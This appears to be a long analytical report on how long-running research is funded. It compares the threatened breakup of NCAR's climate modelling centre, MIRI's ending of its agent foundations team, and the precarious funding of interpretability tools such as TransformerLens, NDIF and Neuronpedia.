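A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates, in short steps of simulated time, how air, water and heat move between them. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so scientists represent them with approximate formulas and adjust those formulas until the simulated climate resembles the real one. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado leads development of the main American community model, which has well over a million lines of code. Its developers replace only a few parts at a time.

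| NCAR model | Released | International comparison it entered | UN climate report that used the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCSM3 | 2004 | CMIP3 | 2007 |
| CCSM4 | 2010 | CMIP5 | 2013 |
| CESM2 | 2018 | CMIP6 | 2021 |

A generation of climate models lasts six to eight years, longer than almost any project grant. A scientist on a three-year grant can write a better formula for clouds but will seldom see it through to a released model, because someone must first make it work with the ocean and land components, readjust the whole model and rerun the tests. National centres do most of that work on core funding, which is steady money for an institute's staff and facilities. These centres include the Met Office Hadley Centre in Britain, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany and several in the United States under different agencies. Universities use short grants to develop and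 test individual parts.

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) makes climate models comparable. Each centre runs the same experiments, such as raising carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year, and publishes the output in a common format. For CMIP6 the centres also had to simulate at least 500 years of pre-industrial climate. They pay for their own computing. For more than 25 years scientists volunteered to design the experiments and settle the rules alongside their other work, and CMIP got an international project office only in 2022. Most of the volunteers could do this because they had salaries from institutions that counted such work as part of the job. A researcher whose whole salary comes from a project grant would have to do it in their own time.

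Easterbrook and Johns (2009), in *Engineering the Software for Understanding Climate Change*, found that Met Office scientists wrote their climate model code themselves, with little formal training in software engineering, but had developed elaborate tests of their own. Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing climate model software quality*, found far fewer recorded defects per line in three leading climate models than in well-known open-source programs of similar size, though scientists may simply record fewer of their bugs. Still, scientists who have worked on the same code for decades seem able to maintain it well without being professional programmers.

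People who build climate models are hard to keep. In 2012 a National Academies committee recommended that American modelling centres offer traineeships of three to five years after the doctorate, with better pay and faster promotion for model builders. NCAR's supercomputing centre in Wyoming costs nearly $30 million a year to run and has 60 full-time staff, according to the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*. It served 3,752 researchers in a year, at about $8,000 each. Its staff need months or years of training, and hardly any of their work would count as a discovery.

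### The plan to break up NCAR

NCAR had about the most secure arrangement in American science. NSF founded it in 1960 as a federally funded research and development centre, a legal form meant for long-term needs that existing institutions can't meet as well. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of 129 universities and colleges, has run it ever since.

On 16 December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced on social media that NSF would break up NCAR. Nobody had warned NCAR or UCAR. In January NSF asked the public for ideas, with a deadline of 13 March. On 12 February, before the deadline, it told NCAR that it had already decided to give the supercomputing centre to another operator. An NSF official replied "Because NSF has said so" when UCAR's managers asked why.

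UCAR sued in March. On 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer, finding that NSF had probably acted unlawfully because it gave no reasons and ignored its own consultation. Axios' *Judge blocks NCAR lab transfer* (2026) notes that officials had complained about climate "alarmism" and diversity policies, but that NSF did not make those arguments in court. Jackson thought the motive might have been a dispute between President Trump and Colorado over the imprisonment of a former county clerk.

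*Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, by the time of the ruling, UCAR had lost eight specialists who worked directly with the supercomputer and 16 people from its other laboratories. Four of the eight said they left because of uncertainty about the organisation's future. They left before any transfer took place, much as staff in American biology labs start looking for jobs before a grant runs out. Three important posts in user support stayed empty, so researchers elsewhere got worse help.

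The injunction covers only the supercomputing centre, and UCAR wants the court to make it permanent. NSF had also proposed to hand over two research aircraft and narrow NCAR's research, and UCAR's wider claims are still before the court. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning charity, filed a separate suit in August (Clark 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). In an amended complaint, UCAR cites an email in which a White House official asked agencies to propose immediate actions against Colorado (Booth 2026, *New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled*). *Demand Transparency from UCAR on the Dismissal of NCAR Director* (2026), a petition, says that UCAR dismissed NCAR's director in November, three years before the contract ended, and asks for the reasons.

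Other American modelling groups faced similar threats. The 2026 budget proposal would have abolished the NOAA research office that runs the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, one of the oldest climate modelling centres. In 2025, NASA gave up the New York building of its Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which has its own climate model.

Core funding spared NCAR from competing for renewal every three years, but a change of government put the whole institution at risk at once. The supercomputing centre has survived so far because administrative law requires a federal agency to give reasons for such a decision, and because a consortium could afford to go to court. A private foundation can generally decline to renew a grant without explaining itself. A safety institute that relies on one donor therefore has less protection than NCAR had, and one that relies on a single government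 takes on the same political risk. LawZero is somewhat better placed because both Canada and Germany have promised it money.

### Why several centres help

If the United States closed all its modelling groups, climate scientists would lose a great deal, but centres in Britain, Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere would still run models and contribute to CMIP. No single grant to NCAR, however long, could have provided that protection. The centres are less independent than their number suggests, though. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that many models share code or ideas, so several can have the same error. Shared code also helps a field that loses a centre, because people elsewhere already know part of what the closed group knew.

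Climate science got its many centres as a by-product of weather forecasting. Governments want their own forecasts, and the same computers, staff and code can support a climate model. AI safety has no comparable public service that would keep ten institutes open in ten countries, so its funders would have to pay for duplication deliberately. Two groups that both relied on Coefficient Giving for funding would hardly be independent.

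Duplicating work also makes more sense for carbon dioxide than for most safety research. The Mauna Loa readings from 1958 have become more valuable with every year added to the record. Interpretability software goes out of date much faster, because AI companies replace their models within months. If its maintainers stop for two years, they mostly lose users and compatibility, and a new team may do better to start over. A climate model is in between, because the computers it runs on change but most of its code describes physics that won't change.

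The closest parallel in AI to Keeling's record would be a series of measurements of AI systems, repeated the same way every year. Companies withdraw old models, after which nobody outside the company can test how often those models cheated or misled users. Such a series needs a fixed set of tests and people who will rerun them even when the results are dull, and a reviewer would probably find it routine in its third year. Scripps kept its record going on $350,000 to $700,000 a year, roughly the cost of a few researchers, so a second team, preferably with a different funder, could repeat the tests cheaply.

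## What happened to agent foundations when funders' priorities changed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, was the main home of agent foundations until the end of June 2024, when it parted with the team that did this work because its leaders no longer expected results in time. This was an internal decision, unlike the threat to NCAR, which came from the government that pays for it. MIRI was not short of money. That December, MIRI (2024) reported reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years.

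MIRI had funded agent foundations since 2013. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such machines safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build a community of people who took the problem seriously, and it started doing mathematics full time only after that.

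### Probabilities for unproved statements

MIRI's researchers asked, for example, when a machine much cleverer than its makers could trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict in detail, and what it should believe about a mathematical statement it hasn't had time to prove. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues gave an answer to the second question in a September 2016 paper called *Logical Induction*. MIRI said their method assigns reasonable probabilities to conjectures and "outpaces deduction".

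The paper's definition uses an imaginary market. On each day *n* the reasoner posts a price *P*ₙ(φ), between 0 and 1, for every statement φ. The price is the reasoner's probability that φ is true, and a ticket on φ pays 1 if it is. A slow but reliable prover adds to a list of proved statements over time. Traders are computer programs that read the prices and buy or sell tickets. They have to be fast, so a trader's computing time on day *n* may grow only as a fixed power of *n*.

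A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings are not, across every outcome for the unsettled statements that is consistent with the prover's list. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no fast trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose the claim on day one is that the 10th decimal digit of π is a 7, on day two that the 100th is, on day three that the 1,000th is, and so on. If these digits look random to any program as fast as the traders, the price of the day's claim must approach 1/10. If it stayed at 0.3, a trader could sell a ticket every day and keep about 0.2 on average, because only one ticket in ten pays out, as long as it limited how much it had at stake on unsettled claims. Similarly, if a fast program can list theorems, one a day, the price of each day's theorem must approach 1, even if the prover won't reach it for centuries.

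Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist, by describing a program that is one. Each day the program merges the traders it has considered so far into one trader, capping what each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist, by a standard argument in which one raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell.

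The result is a definition of good reasoning under limited computing time, and it took about three years of full-time research. Along the way the team wrote up weaker answers, including a condition called inductive coherence and a paper on learning from feedback that can arrive after any delay. The program that satisfies the definition is much too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor may post silly prices for a million days first.

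### The review of 2016

A funder who looked at the programme in the spring of 2016 would have seen the weaker answers but not the good one. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did almost exactly that. MIRI took in about $1.6 million in 2015 and spent slightly more, and Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers.

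Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of how it assessed MIRI's research. MIRI chose five recent results for the assessment. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, reviewed the four that MIRI had written up. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. MIRI hadn't written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so no outside academic saw it. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it from a presentation.

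The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though one thought few computer scientists could have done the work in a paper on machine-checked proofs. The advisers compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. That may well have been true, but the prediction was of little use to a funder, since a group making no progress could have predicted the same thing.

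The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Better theorems would not have answered this objection, because it was about timing.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It doubted its own judgement because so few people were qualified to assess the work, and it wanted the field to include researchers who expected standard approaches to fail. It also warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case. MIRI's funding base had already grown, because a private donor, Blake Borgeson, had given it $300,000 shortly before, according to MIRI (2016).

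The stronger case came 13 months later. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Mainly because of that review, the funder raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount, although its advisers remained sceptical on balance.

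The 2016 review took place a few months before the programme's best result, which could be an argument for longer grants. But the short grant did little damage, because MIRI had reserves to fall back on, and it gave the funder a reason to look again soon. It is worrying that so much depended on one reader. Without that reader's review, MIRI would probably have got only another $500,000, even though the theorem would have been the same.

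### Six gifts

After 2017 the sums grew quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports that a committee set the amount of the next grant by pooling its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy set its 2020 grant the same way. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) then announced two very large private gifts.

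| Date | Donor | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $0.5m | one year |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75m | three years |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65m | two years |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7m | two years |
| May 2021 | an anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6m | at most $2.5m a year until 2024, the rest from 2025 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $4.4m | no time limit announced |

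Open Philanthropy's overlapping grants supported MIRI almost without a break from 2016 into 2022. In 2020 and 2021 they amounted to about 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020). Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was supposed to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid instead, according to an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky 2019). MIRI lost no money, but a grantee of a smaller funder could not have counted on the shortfall being covered.

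MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) described the anonymous investor's gift as working "like a multi-year grant". The last instalment became available nearly four years after the gift was announced, longer than the three-year commitment Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving in 2026.

### How MIRI changed its mind

Most of the Open Philanthropy money was general support, so MIRI could move it between projects. In 2017 its leaders turned their main effort to a new, mostly unpublished programme, seeking a way to build AI on foundations other than today's method of training neural networks. MIRI hired eight research staff in the two years to December 2019, according to MIRI (2019). A year later Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the new programme had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, a flawed theory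 or the difficulty of the subject. But the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline, and he thought it better to give up and look for something else.

Garrabrant and others had meanwhile continued working on agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. A draft by Kosoy received very mixed reviews in 2016, and a revised version with Appel as co-author seems to have appeared in a journal in 2020. Four years from draft to journal is slow, though not unusual in mathematics.

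In hindsight, MIRI's Agent Foundations team looks like a better use of money than its larger research push of 2020 and 2021. Asked about past successes during the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI staff member called the team a "slam dunk" for its time and said the push had produced essentially nothing, but still thought the push had been the right bet (MIRI, 2025).

When the two big gifts arrived in May 2021, MIRI had already begun to cut back its alignment research. It held no formal fundraiser from 2020 to 2024 because it didn't need one. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed unless such an agreement allowed more time for it.

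MIRI's June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) reported the end of its Agent Foundations team. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the team, had become increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

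### Whether longer grants would have saved the team

The record shows no missed renewal, which suggests that short grants did not end the programme. MIRI stopped it despite having overlapping multi-year grants, general support and a gift spread over five calendar years. Its leaders acted like funders who decide to fund only work that will finish before transformative AI, although MIRI was the host institution. Their view also ended up close to the one Open Philanthropy's advisers had held eight years earlier.

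The deadline can't be the whole explanation. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was nine years away. If that was right, a six-year programme had better than even odds of finishing before AGI arrived. So Yudkowsky and Soares must have expected AGI sooner than their colleagues did, thought that agent foundations needed much longer than six years, or doubted that it would work at all. The evidence best fits the last explanation. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's newsletter (MIRI 2024), a staff member who was glad that the research existed wrote that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

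A commenter in the same discussion asked why MIRI, which was campaigning for a pause in AI development, would drop research that might need the time a pause would provide. The staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and was open to projects that would pay off only if a pause came. That is a fair answer for an organisation with limited attention, but if governments did agree to a pause, the world would need people who had kept up with this mathematics, and in 2024 MIRI stopped employing some of the few who had. Another commenter wanted the theory ready for a period when AI systems could help with it, much as Nesov later argued.

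Funding could have changed the outcome more through the terms of the grants than through their length. General support let MIRI's leaders follow their own judgement, which is why researchers and funders like it. In 2017 and again in 2024, the leaders' judgement led away from agent foundations. A grant restricted to the agent foundations team would have made their loss of hope matter less, particularly if the researchers could have taken the grant to another employer. A funder who wants a theory group to survive its host's change of mind has to fund the group specifically.

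A bigger grant in 2016 would have been less likely to help. Four to six more researchers a year earlier might have produced more theorems, but MIRI soon had money for hiring anyway, and its leaders chose to put most of their effort into other work.

Most donors stayed with MIRI after it changed course. In December 2024, MIRI was unsure whether those who had funded its research in 2019 would fund campaigning. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had received $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. It also reports that these gifts, together with the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history, roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's gift is larger than any grant Open Philanthropy made to MIRI while MIRI was still a research institute.

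### Researchers on their own

Abram Demski had worked at MIRI on the problem of when one intelligence can trust another. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) describes being out of a job for more than a month. MIRI's deliberations about the team had taken up much of the research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting took more of it afterwards. Demski set up a page where readers could pay a monthly subscription, and wrote that this would be much nicer than regularly having to justify the work in grant applications. The damage looks much like that of a funding gap in a biology laboratory, although nobody had missed a grant payment.

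Some supporters set up an organisation called AFFINE to try to give the team a new home. They applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but got only small sums. One of them reported that each person would most likely still apply separately.

Agent foundations researchers outside MIRI had long lived that way. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 to test an idea about which concepts different minds would share, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). That was fairly close to the fund's lifetime average of about $43,000. The fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million. MIRI received almost exactly the same total from the six gifts in the table.

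A grant of that size pays one person for a year at most, and the money behind it was also insecure. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The fund told its donors that when it tried to become more independent in 2023, it put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants it would otherwise have made. An independent theorist indirectly had the same dominant funder as MIRI, but got much less notice of funding changes.

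Grants to individuals can also end for reasons unrelated to research. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to Wentworth because it objected to his public statements. Manifund notes that he had already received a smaller, faster grant from the same fund.

### Foundations in a bigger field

A dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, which one writer compiled in 2026, gives some idea of how the field changed around these people. Foundations and strategy make up 67 per cent of its events for 2005–2013 and 6 per cent for 2024–2026. The category is broad and includes forecasting and general reasoning about global risks as well as agent foundations. The compiler warns that the counts reflect which events the dataset includes, not how much work people did, and the dataset covers recent years much more thoroughly.

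The percentages also represent very small numbers of events. The dataset has nine events for 2005–2013, so 67 per cent is six of them. It has about 80 for 2024–2026, and 6 per cent of those is five. On this count, foundational work held roughly steady while evaluations, interpretability, government institutes and new companies grew. Agent foundations alone did worse, since its only recorded event after 2021 is MIRI's change of direction. Researchers kept publishing on the subject, but a definition posted on a web forum is easy to miss in a count of summits and new organisations.

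### What a theorist can apply for now

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Its lead explains in *Closing the LTFF* that the managers, most of them part-time, had found more valuable things to do. Many of the grants they were most excited about, including grants to individuals rather than organisations, also created the most legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. Other funders had meanwhile set up large programmes for small safety grants. Independent theorists lost a funder, though none of these reasons was a judgement on the research. The fund's giving had already fallen from $5–6 million a year up to 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025.

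Its successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with about $1 million and a full-time head. The fund supports individuals and new organisations, typically with less than $150,000, and promises to tolerate failure. It concentrates on starting new projects, which suits a mathematician who wants to try agent foundations for six months better than one in the seventh year of a research programme. By 1 November the fund had not published any grants.

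The Corrigibility Research Fund is a separate and much smaller venture. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off without resisting, and corrigibility has been a theme of MIRI's work for years. Max Harms, who manages the fund, complains in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) that nearly all safety money goes to evaluations, control and interpretability. The first round drew more than 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total, and the fund gave $132,000 to eight of them (*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*). Harms thought many more deserved money.

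Six of the eight mostly plan experiments, games or studies with existing language models. A philosophy graduate and an economist received $20,000 to spend eight weeks on a formal definition of corrigibility, with proofs that a computer can check. Rubi Hudson, who had already written a theoretical paper on the subject, received another $20,000 for a new research group. Eight weeks is a short time to find a definition, since MIRI's team needed about three years for logical induction, but the pair will have AI systems to help with the proofs. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for finished work, but prizes are little use to researchers who need a salary before they can start.

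Iliad, an organisation for foundational alignment research, keeps agent foundations researchers in touch with one another. It says about 35 people attended its third Agent Foundations conference, held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. It takes funding applications all year, including from people outside universities, but doesn't publish the size of its grants. The UK's Alignment Project has more to spend, with £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI. It funds mathematics, but only on short grants. Resolution has enough money for years of theoretical work and includes agent foundations among its subjects, so its hiring may matter more than any of these grants.

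Many of the applicants whom the smaller funds rejected or could not reach have since applied to Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round that started in July 2026 and lets several donors use the same evaluators. It expected to give away about $45 million in its first round, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. Its 15 evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Soares and Benson-Tilsen co-wrote the logical induction paper, so applicants in agent foundations will at least have judges who know the subject, although Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded by 2024 that the field was moving too slowly.

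## Who maintains the shared tools of interpretability research

A theorist can keep thinking between grants, but interpretability researchers also need software, servers and data that other people keep running. Most of the tools are free, and small teams maintain them on grants that have lasted from two months to four years.

### What the tools do and why they cost money every year

When a language model reads a sentence, each layer passes lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Suppose researchers want to know where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They run it on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and save the activations. Then they replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and run the model again, but paste the saved numbers into one layer. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that layer was carrying the information. They can't do this through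 a company's chat service, which only takes in text and returns text.

TransformerLens, a free software library, makes such experiments easy. Its first design contained one general-purpose language model, and the maintainers rewrote every new model to fit it, so that researchers could write an experiment once and run it on all of them. According to Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, this became the library's biggest problem because each new type of model took a lot of programming, any difference from the original was a possible bug, and requests for new models piled up. The maintainers spent more than a year on a different design, which leaves the original model's code alone and adds an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies where each layer is.

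Version 3.0 came out in April 2026 and supports 48 types of model, about twice as many as version 2.0. Somebody still has to write an adapter for each new type and check its output against the original model's. The maintainers also keep old names and settings working so that earlier experiments still run. Larson may drop some of that support in the next major version because of the work it takes to maintain.

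Large models also need more hardware than most university groups can spare. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, which takes ten or more top-end graphics processors (GPUs). Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed the machine learning literature and found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. They built two linked tools to close it. With nnsight, a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop. The library records the steps without running them, sends them to a computer that already holds the model, and returns the results.

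The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University in Boston runs those computers. NDIF explains that supercomputing centres normally allocate machines to one job at a time, whereas many users can share a single loaded copy of a model. This makes each experiment much cheaper, but NDIF has to keep the model loaded even when nobody is using it.

Neuronpedia is a public library of what researchers have found inside models. For several years the standard view has been that single neurons are hard to interpret because they mix unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, called a feature dictionary. Ideally, one feature responds to legal language and another to French cooking. Neuronpedia shows the texts that activate each feature, often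 with an explanation written by an AI model. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, counted more than 60 million features and similar items from 11 models. A dictionary made for one model is of little use for a very different one, so the library needs new dictionaries and explanations whenever researchers move on to new models.

The tools also depend on one another. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, maintains SAELens, the dictionary-training software that Neuronpedia uses heavily. Anthropic released circuit-tracer, which maps how features influence one another on the way to a model's answer. In January 2026 Neuronpedia reported that circuit-tracer could work through nnsight, and so with many more models. If nnsight's developers lost their funding, users of Neuronpedia, which a different organisation runs, would eventually notice.

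### Who pays, and what happens when the money ends

NDIF has the largest and longest of the grants. NSF announced $9 million for it, and the award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal record. NSF is releasing the money in steps, and had committed $1.6 million at the start and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025. In return, Northeastern has to host the models, develop the software and run a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

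Besides the $9 million, NDIF uses DeltaAI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois, and computing from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Its work therefore depends on several government decisions, and NSF, the agency that tried to break up NCAR, makes the main one.

The federal record lists no successor to the award. A possible source of further funding appeared in July 2026, when NSF invested $83 million in shared data systems and included a category for projects moving to national-scale operations. A platform led by the University of California, Los Angeles, won money in that category. NDIF would fit the category well by 2028 if NSF repeats the programme and counts access to AI models as a data system.

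NDIF's director, David Bau, started asking for longer support less than a year into the grant. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked the US government for sustained funding and dedicated computing, mostly citing competition with China. Research on the internals of reasoning models had centred on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a similar case. Charles Keeling similarly kept his carbon dioxide record going by finding sponsors who had their own reasons to fund it.

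TransformerLens had far less money. In 2025 its lead maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked donors for $10,000 for two months of work and $3,000 for an assistant, according to Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*. A total of $30,000 would have kept the library going until the end of the year. More than 500 public code projects relied on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. Neel Nanda, who created the library but had long since stopped maintaining it, paid for the two months. Meyer later reported having enough money for full-time development until the end of the year.

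By February 2026 Meyer had stepped back and Jonah Larson had taken over as main maintainer. Larson gives no reason for the change, and it may have had nothing to do with money. The handover went well because the two had worked together before, Larson had been contributing since the autumn, and Meyer stayed available to answer questions. Without such a successor, version 3.0 might have remained an unfinished beta after more than a year of work.

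Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in 2023 on small sums, including $2,500 from Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, and a separate $25,000 grant. Lin warned that a three-month grant was about to run out and that he had been paying some of the bills himself. By 9 February 2024 the money had run out, and he was paying all the costs himself while he applied for more funding. He worked over 70 hours a week and did all the programming, design, repairs and fundraising.

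Lin's budget for a year, in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, was $250,000. Servers and databases accounted for $3,000–5,000 a month, contractors for another $3,000 a month, and Lin's taxes and living costs for nearly all the rest, so most of the money was to pay one person. The budget covered hosting GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, and Lin noted that larger models would need expensive GPUs.

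The Long-Term Future Fund then ended Neuronpedia's funding gap. By 2025 Lin was also thanking the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which has about one full-time staff member. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed.

### Why project grants fit badly

Funders calling for proposals usually ask what the applicant will discover. Schmidt Sciences judged proposals to its 2026 interpretability call on fit with its research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team and value for money. It wanted contributions, ideally "field-shaping" ones, on detecting and preventing deception by language models. A proposal to keep the TransformerLens library working for three years could do well on feasibility and value for money but badly on nearly all the other criteria, though many of the winners would probably use it.

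The call partly addresses the problem by letting grantees ask for computing and for help from professional software engineers through the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, but this support ends when the project does. AI Forge's one-year awards have a similar limitation, although each is large enough to run several of these tools for that year. A university also has to lead the work, so Decode Research could not apply by itself.

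User fees would be hard to collect because the code is free to copy and a project that didn't pay would lose nothing. A fee of $120 a year from each of 500 dependent projects would cover Meyer's 2025 rate of $60,000, but even a small fee would put off students who are trying out the field. Users do contribute code, and Larson thanks many of them, but someone has to check each contribution. Larson's first job after the release was to work through the backlog.

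Resolution, a large user of shared interpretability tools, has promised grants for them. This partly answers the question of who will pay to maintain the tools, but Resolution has not said how much it will give.

Well-funded companies mostly build tools for their own use. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, wanted to study Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with more than a trillion parameters. Its *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers modified a fast server program to save activations as the model ran, then applied the company's main methods to the whole model in one night. Goodfire also sells access to a platform named Ember. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* reports a $50 million round that included Anthropic, and PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* (2026) reports a further $150 million in February 2026. The two rounds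 total 22 times NSF's grant to NDIF.

Some private work does reach the public. Neuronpedia hosts tools from Anthropic and feature dictionaries from Google DeepMind, which probably cost more to build than any grant here could have covered. But the companies choose what to release, and they generally keep the internals of their best models closed. Bau and colleagues propose that companies run outsiders' experiments on their own secure servers, as NDIF does, so that nobody could copy the models. This would make software like NDIF's more valuable, but no company has to agree to the arrangement.

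### How much research the traceable money supports

Nobody publishes a total for what interpretability research costs. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made two more grants, one of $737,000 for research, open course materials and mentoring (*Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*) and one of $116,072 (*Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2023). The table adds these to the sums for the tools and counts the full amount requested for Neuronpedia as if Lin had received it.

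| Recipient | Sum | Length | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | $9m | 4 years | $2.25m |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | 2 years | $369,000 |
| Neuronpedia (requested) | $250,000 | 1 year | $250,000 |
| Northeastern University | $116,072 | counted as 1 year | $116,000 |
| TransformerLens | $13,000 | 2 months | $78,000 |

The traceable grants total about $3.1 million a year, although they fall in different years between 2023 and 2028. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100–200 people work full time on taking models apart to find their algorithms. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* adds 30–60. If each person costs $150,000 a year, which is probably low for company staff, this work costs between $20 million and $39 million a year. The traceable grants equal 8–16 per cent of that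 cost, and TransformerLens and Neuronpedia together come to 1 or 2 per cent of it.

The missing money is partly company salaries and partly grants that nobody itemises. Manifund estimates in its grants database that AISTOF has given $47 million, but it lists individual grants for only 9 per cent of that. Coefficient Giving leaves even its grant to Resolution off its public list. The comparison therefore shows only that very little of the publicly reported money can be traced to the tools, not that interpretability is cheap.

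Published research is just as hard to match to a funder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's methods and unsolved questions. Its 29 authors include Nanda, Bau and Joseph Bloom, who persuaded Lin to build for researchers, alongside staff of Google DeepMind, Goodfire and several universities and charities. No grant paid for the paper, but several paid for parts of the work it reviews. NDIF asks users to cite its own paper and to email the team about whatever they publish, because otherwise it would struggle to show a funder what its servers were used for.

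### When the method changes

These are good reasons to pay maintainers for longer, but a funder who had done so in 2023 or 2024 could easily have paid for the wrong thing. Neuronpedia began as a reference work on the individual neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin then turned it into a game in which players guessed what each neuron responded to. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and rebuilt the site around feature dictionaries, then the most popular method in the field.

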